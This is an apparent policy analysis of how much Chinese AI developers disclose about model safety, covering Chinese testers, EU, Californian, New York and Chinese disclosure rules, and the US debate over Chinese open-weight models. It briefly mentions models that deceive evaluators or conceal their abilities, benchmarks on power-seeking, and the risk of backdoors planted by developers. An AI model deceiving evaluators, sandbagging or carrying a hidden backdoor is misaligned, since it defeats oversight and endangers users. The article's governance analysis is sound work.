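Alibaba disclosed more about Qwen4-Max's safeguards than Chinese developers usually do. *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards* (Singh, 2026) reports that the company sorted its training data by purpose, keeping material on finding and fixing software flaws and removing material on attacks. The company also added training to protect against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. According to Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*, Alibaba said its internal tests found no evidence that the model would significantly help users with dangerous tasks.

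People outside Alibaba can do little to check that last statement. The company had not published a model card or technical report at launch, so readers do not know which tests it ran or what counted as significant. Outsiders can retrain the public version of Kimi K3.1 Pro to see how easily the missing hacking skills come back, but they can only send prompts to Qwen4-Max, which also keeps criminals from retraining it.

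### Chinese testers

Chinese organisations also test models, which could in principle make up for what developers leave out. The most active official tester is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. In July 2025 it rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu for safety and security. It rated one as a "controllable" risk, three as low and nine as medium, which leaves two in a higher category. However, ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT has not named the models in most of the results it reports. A regulator who knows the names can use such results to press a particular developer, but the public can't tell which models are risky.

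CAICT has also published little about the most serious risks. Its benchmark had covered power-seeking and hostility to humanity, but its update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination (making things up), according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*. All 15 models hallucinated more than 10% of the time.

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory has been more open. The newsletter Import AI describes the laboratory's roughly 100-page safety assessment of around 20 Chinese and Western models. The results resembled those of Western laboratories. The assessment is the best counterexample to the idea that Chinese institutions do not examine these risks, although it covers models from 2025.

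China also has a body, CnAISDA, that represents it in discussions with other countries' AI safety institutes. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the body did not seem set up to test frontier models itself, as Britain's AISI does.

### What the law requires

Laws can require companies to disclose what they would rather keep private, but often only to officials. The table compares the main rules as of December 2026.

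| Rule | What the public gets | What officials get |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A summary of the training data | Technical documentation and test results on request; reports of serious incidents with the riskiest models |
| California's SB 53 | The company's safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Summaries of the risks from models in use inside the company; reports of critical incidents |
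| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The company's safety framework | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours |
| China's rules on generative AI services | The names of services that have registered | The company's own security assessment and its filing |

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the European Union to document it, wherever the company is based. Models under a free and open licence are partly exempt if their weights, architecture and usage information are public. Their developers must still publish a summary of the training data and respect copyright, but need not prepare the technical documentation for officials or for companies building on the model.

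The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, about half the estimate for GPT-4. Developers of such models, open or closed, must test them, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Most of the resulting information goes to the European Commission's AI Office. Companies that follow the Code of Practice send the office a full framework and a report on each model, and publish only summaries, and only where needed.

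Outsiders will often find it hard to tell whether an open-weight model is exempt. Only two of the 41 releases that Islam and Zaman examined disclosed their training computation in enough detail to earn credit for it. A developer must notify the Commission when a model crosses the computation limit, so officials may know whether it is exempt when the public does not. The exemption also depends on the licence. Commission guidelines exclude licences that restrict large users or require separate permission for some commercial uses. Webster reports that Moonshot and Alibaba have asked companies that host their models for a share of revenue, so their models might not qualify, whatever their size.

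The exemption is reasonable for research models, but it excuses developers from sharing what they have already found in their own tests. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for choosing language models in the German public sector, notes that poor documentation shifts the work of assessing risk from the developer to the institution that adopts the model. A town council is much less able to do that work than a developer such as Alibaba.

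California's SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Since January 2026 it has applied to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting later fine-tuning. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework. They must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk for each new model and describe how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

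Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 models with less computation than the limit. If its figure includes all the training the law counts, the company did not have to report on those models, and anything it published about them was voluntary.

SB 53 covers one of the things Xu said only the companies might know. Large developers must regularly send California's emergency services office a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which can include models nobody outside the company has seen. State law exempts these summaries from public records requests. A few California officials may now learn something about unreleased American models, but outside researchers and people in China will not.

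New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and lawmakers then amended to resemble California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Federal politicians may override both states' laws. An executive order from President Trump uses federal funding and enforcement against state AI laws, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67*. The Frontier Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would replace some state laws with national duties. It would require all the frontier developers it covers to publish transparency reports, and larger ones to also have a yearly independent audit, according to Hashim's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*.

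In China, a company must assess its own security and register with the internet regulator before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The accompanying national standard lists 31 risks, most of which concern content, such as material that undermines the state or discriminates. Developers therefore have more to fear if their model gives a politically unacceptable answer than if it can build an attack on a browser. SemiAnalysis likewise concluded that the binding rules mainly govern applications and do not require developers to assess or publish risks based on a model's capabilities.

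Chinese officials are paying more attention to capability, but not yet through binding rules. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that the Cybersecurity Law, revised in October 2025, now commits the government to better risk monitoring and evaluation of AI. The third version of the government's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2026, lists models that deceive evaluators or conceal their abilities, but it imposes no duties linked to capability. In an earlier index, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute said that mandatory labelling and incident reporting gave Chinese firms "stronger baseline accountability" on some measures, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*.

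China's standards body has begun drafting rules on how developers release open models and how others reuse them, and the planning ministry has tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. If the final rules require a safety assessment before release, what the public learns about a model's risks will depend largely on whether the developer has to publish the assessment with the weights or only give it to the regulator.

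### The argument over Chinese open models

The Chinese government presents open models as a public good. Xinhua argues that they let companies in poorer countries build their own services and keep control of their data, and accuses some American companies of using closed models to protect monopolies. Webster warns against taking this as unconditional support. Xi Jinping praised open source in a July speech but also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance the two.

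Webster suggests several reasons why officials have allowed the releases. They may be confident that surveillance would catch dissidents who misused a model at home, and they may doubt that a slightly better model would help foreign hackers much. Chinese experts have also told Webster that American companies, being about six months ahead, will probably run into any extraordinary danger first, giving Beijing time to block a release. This is a more careful version of Xu's position, but it only works if American companies report what they find. Under the American rules above, many of the most useful reports would go to American officials in confidence.

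Some American companies, like Beijing, favor open models, though for their own reasons. On 24 July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and more than 20 others published a letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, which they said would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign it, Su (2026) notes in *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, an article in the state-run Global Times. The split matches commercial interests fairly closely, since Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed ones. The passages Su quotes discuss competition and spreading the technology through the economy, but not how to establish that a model is safe to release.

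Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives, published the opposing case on 20 November after a seven-month investigation. They want to ban Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They accuse Beijing of using cheap, widely available models to make other countries dependent on China. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that open models help China by spreading cheap AI through its factories, logistics and robotics.

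The chairmen have good evidence that American companies rely on these models. In August, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that sends customers' requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers are probably more interested in cheap models than most, but the figure also leaves out everyone who runs a model privately. Cursor, an American company that makes a popular programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. Moonshot had published K2.5 without a safety evaluation or any other disclosure about its dangers. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor now plans to explore moving away from Chinese models because of geopolitical risk.

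The security case is weaker. The chairmen warned that ordinary evaluations might miss problems in Chinese models as they become more capable. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls this "a bit handwavy" because any AI system could have hidden problems. That is fair, but a developer under the authority of a rival government has more reason than most to plant a backdoor, and no scanner can yet rule one out. The worry is greater for a closed Chinese model such as Qwen4-Max, which outsiders cannot scan at all.

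Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March as Japan's largest model, with some government funding, but did not make clear that it was built on DeepSeek V3. People discovered this by reading the configuration files released with the weights. If Rakuten had offered the model only through an API, they would have had to guess from its answers.

A ban on federal use would not stop criminals from downloading the same weights. The House report's most useful proposal for addressing that risk may be an American open-weight programme with shared evaluation infrastructure. If the programme let university groups fine-tune the largest models, including Chinese ones, those groups could run the tests that few outsiders can now afford.
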